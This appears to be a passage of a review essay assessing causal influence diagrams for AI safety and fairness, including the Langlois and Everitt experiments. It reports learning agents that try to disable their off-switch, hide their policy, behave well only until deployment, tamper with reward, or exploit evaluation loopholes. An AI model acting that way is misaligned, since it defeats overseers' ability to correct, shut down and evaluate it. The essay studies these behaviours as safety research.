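The main example is a country that sends explicit or vague warnings to an adversary. In the equilibrium analysed, the country's expected payoff is 0 whether its allies force it to send an explicit warning or a vague one. The choice of warning therefore has no effect on its expected payoff, and explicit warnings are correlated with high payoffs only because strong countries send them.

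This illustrates the difference between observing and intervening, but it doesn't show how to deter anyone. The payoffs are invented, such as −1,000 for an adversary that attacks a strong country, and the model uses no data on real conflicts. To use the model, an analyst would need to ask experts for the payoffs and probabilities.

Vonk and colleagues point out that military strength may not belong in the graph as an ordinary variable, because a country can decide to build up its forces. They also warn against using the same data to discover a graph and then estimate the effects in it, because this makes the usual confidence intervals invalid. Fairness researchers who learn their graphs from data face the same problem.

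They leave out developments in game theory that rely on counterfactuals, because the practical usefulness of these is in doubt. This doubt concerns a part of the theory that matters for safety, since the definitions of instrumental control incentives and counterfactual fairness both rely on counterfactuals.

### The claim of a common language

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues call causal influence diagrams a "unified language" and list the problems the diagrams had already helped with, all of which concern safety. The 2021 post expresses hope that a precise, widely applicable language will help researchers communicate and build on one another's work. It also lists "fairness and other AGI safety settings" among the next applications, wording that treats fairness as part of safety.

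The best evidence that causal influence diagrams provide a common language comes from work on reward tampering. Several people had proposed remedies without using causal graphs, and Everitt and colleagues found that all of them work by cutting a path through which the agent could gain from tampering. Drawing the remedies in the same way also made their drawbacks easier to compare. Some base the objective on something the agent observed earlier, which can leave the agent with no incentive to learn. Others base it on a hidden variable, such as what the user really wants, which the agent has to infer.

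The post also prompted a small exchange between fields. A commenter, evidently the causal inference researcher Ilya Shpitser, linked to two papers on policies that act only along certain causal paths. The reply said that one of them looked relevant to the group's work in a rather different context, and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language". The next year, the group published its paper on path-specific objectives, which cites work by Shpitser on medical treatments. The comment may have led to that citation, although neither the exchange nor the paper confirms it.

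In their 2023 series on causal foundations, Everitt and colleagues again use the same concepts for safety and fairness, applying response incentives to shutdown commands and to gender in hiring. They suggest that "causal mechanism design" might eventually show whether an agent will respond *appropriately*, which the graph can't show. Mishra and colleagues later used that name for the somewhat different problem of changing the rules of games, and their work doesn't show how to make an agent shut down when asked.

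The post and the series claim that the same concepts apply to fairness and safety. Neither makes the stronger claim that success with fairness would be evidence that the diagrams work for safety.

The Causal Incentives Working Group's interests have moved towards agents. In April 2025 its website listed 20 papers, of which one, from 2022, was mainly about fairness. The newer papers cover subjects such as deception, intention and whether agents need causal models of the world. The list omits some papers by members, but those from 2024 and 2025 on goal-directedness and world models are also about agents. In March 2026 the group still described its aim as safe and fair AI.

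The AI Safety Fundamentals courses include a narrated version of Everitt and colleagues' 2021 post among their resources, which shows that the organisers thought the ideas worth teaching. Armstrong and Gorman's criticism is more relevant to whether the ideas work. It concerns how an agent behaves after a redesign, a question that had not come up in fairness or mechanism design.

### Improvements that could help safety

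Users outside AI safety might improve the methods in ways that safety researchers could adopt. Vonk and colleagues describe one possible improvement, the *causal Bayesian game*, which builds on earlier work by their co-author Mauricio Gonzalez Soto. Its players can disagree about which causal graph is correct and hold beliefs about one another's beliefs. Hammond and colleagues had left such disagreement to other work.

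In one example, an attacker decides whether to strike and a defender decides whether to defend. The defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to know or not know about its capacity to retaliate, while the attacker is certain which of the two graphs is right. Vonk and colleagues report an equilibrium in which the attacker doesn't attack and the defender doesn't defend.

The method isn't yet much help with AI agents. It requires a list of possible graphs, and developers may not know every path by which an agent could affect its reward, so the list could leave some out. It also excludes causal paths from one player's decision to another's, which rules out even the job market game.

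Jørgensen and colleagues' work on fair utilities may be more useful. They ask whether a decision maker would still gain from knowing a sensitive attribute if it already knew everything that ought to count in the decision. Applying this question to safety is an inference rather than a published proposal, but the example of the recommender that chooses between cat and panda posts shows how it might work.

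Suppose that only half of the users come to like pandas after reading about them, and that the others keep clicking each panda post with probability 0.4. All users start with the same interests, which are given to the system. If the system can't distinguish the persuadable users from the others, it does best by showing everyone pandas, for an average of 1.33 clicks. If it could, it would show cats to the others, raising the average to 1.48.

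Knowing who is persuadable is therefore worth 0.15 clicks, even though the system already knows what each user likes. With the redesigned reward, which counts the clicks predicted from original interests, showing cats is the best choice for every user, so this knowledge is worth nothing. A designer could use this comparison to check whether a reward favours persuasion. The comparison would not reveal the problem if all users were equally persuadable, because there would be no differences in persuadability to learn.

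Nothing on the group's website suggests that they have adopted either idea. But in the 2023 series, Everitt and colleagues call a formal understanding of proxies an important open question, while discussing whether gender determined a hiring decision. Armstrong and Gorman's example of the mace shows that safety researchers need that understanding too.

### Checking the predictions

Fairness also offers data, because a developer can train a classifier, change an applicant's gender in the inputs and see whether the prediction changes. This test could show whether the theorems' assumptions are close enough to the truth for the theorems to be useful, though it could not refute the theorems, which follow from those assumptions. For instance, if the graph shows that an optimal predictor can ignore gender, the test would show how often trained predictors ignore it.

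The group's main fairness papers don't include this test. *Agent Incentives* has a worked example without numbers, and Ashurst and colleagues used constructed examples and random models. Jørgensen and colleagues ran an experiment with real defendants, but it measured the effect of changing the utility, not whether a graph had correctly ruled out an incentive.

The group has tested its predictions more directly in safety, although only in toy environments. Everitt and colleagues describe *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), in which Eric Langlois and Everitt study agents whose users can interrupt them or override their actions. The agents learn by different methods, and each method makes its own assumption about what the agent will do next:

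| Learning method | Assumption about the next action | Tries to disable its off-switch? | Tries to hide its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box search, such as evolution | None, since it counts every effect of the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | The agent will take the best action, without interference | No | No |
| Virtual SARSA | The agent will take the action it chose | No | No |
| Empirical SARSA | The agent will take whatever action the user's changes leave it with | Yes | No |

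The last two columns follow from the diagrams. A method that ignores the user's future interference gives the agent no reason to prevent that interference. Langlois and Everitt report that the predictions held in small simulated worlds. In one of these worlds, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before its designers would deploy it, and the black-box methods produced agents that behaved well only until they were deployed.

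This is better evidence for safety than anything from the fairness work, because the agents were learning and the experiment could have contradicted the analysis. But the researchers built the environments, so they knew the correct graphs. The predictions were also not entirely new, since Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already proved related results about Q-learning and SARSA.

### Attracting other researchers

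Wider use could also bring in people who know more about causality or games than most safety researchers do. Shpitser's comment is one example. The group's 2023 paper on games in which players forget what they knew earlier also won a best paper award outside AI safety, at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

Recognition of this kind is good evidence that the mathematics is sound and interesting, but weaker evidence that the diagrams will make AI systems safer, which the judges were probably not trying to assess. The practical benefit would come from outsiders finding mistakes or solving open problems, but this has not happened often because the diagrams have so few independent users.

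### The problem with easy cases

Good results with classifiers may be weak evidence that causal influence diagrams will work for advanced agents. Such results would not resolve the main difficulties with those agents, which are incomplete graphs and unknown optimal policies. This objection is again an inference from the theory's assumptions, and neither Everitt and colleagues nor Vonk and colleagues discuss it.

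Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the diagrams will be useful for advanced agents. They put the chance that the diagrams work well for classifiers at 90% if the diagrams will be useful for advanced agents and 80% if they won't, because classifiers are much easier. Success with classifiers should then raise the 50% to only 53%, while failure should lower it to 33%. This person would learn much more from a failure, so it would make sense to look for cases in fairness where the analysis goes wrong.

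Games are a partial exception to the objection because they contain agents that adapt to one another, as the parts of some AI systems do. If a causal game correctly predicted how firms and customers would respond to a new rule, that would support a part of the theory used in AI safety. Hammond and colleagues could have run such a test by comparing the insurance model's predictions with later prices.

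Results about fairness or markets cannot show whether people can draw a good enough graph for an advanced agent, but researchers could test this directly. Before an evaluation like METR's, they could ask the system's developers to draw every path by which the system might raise its score. Afterwards, they could count the loopholes the system used that were missing from the drawing.
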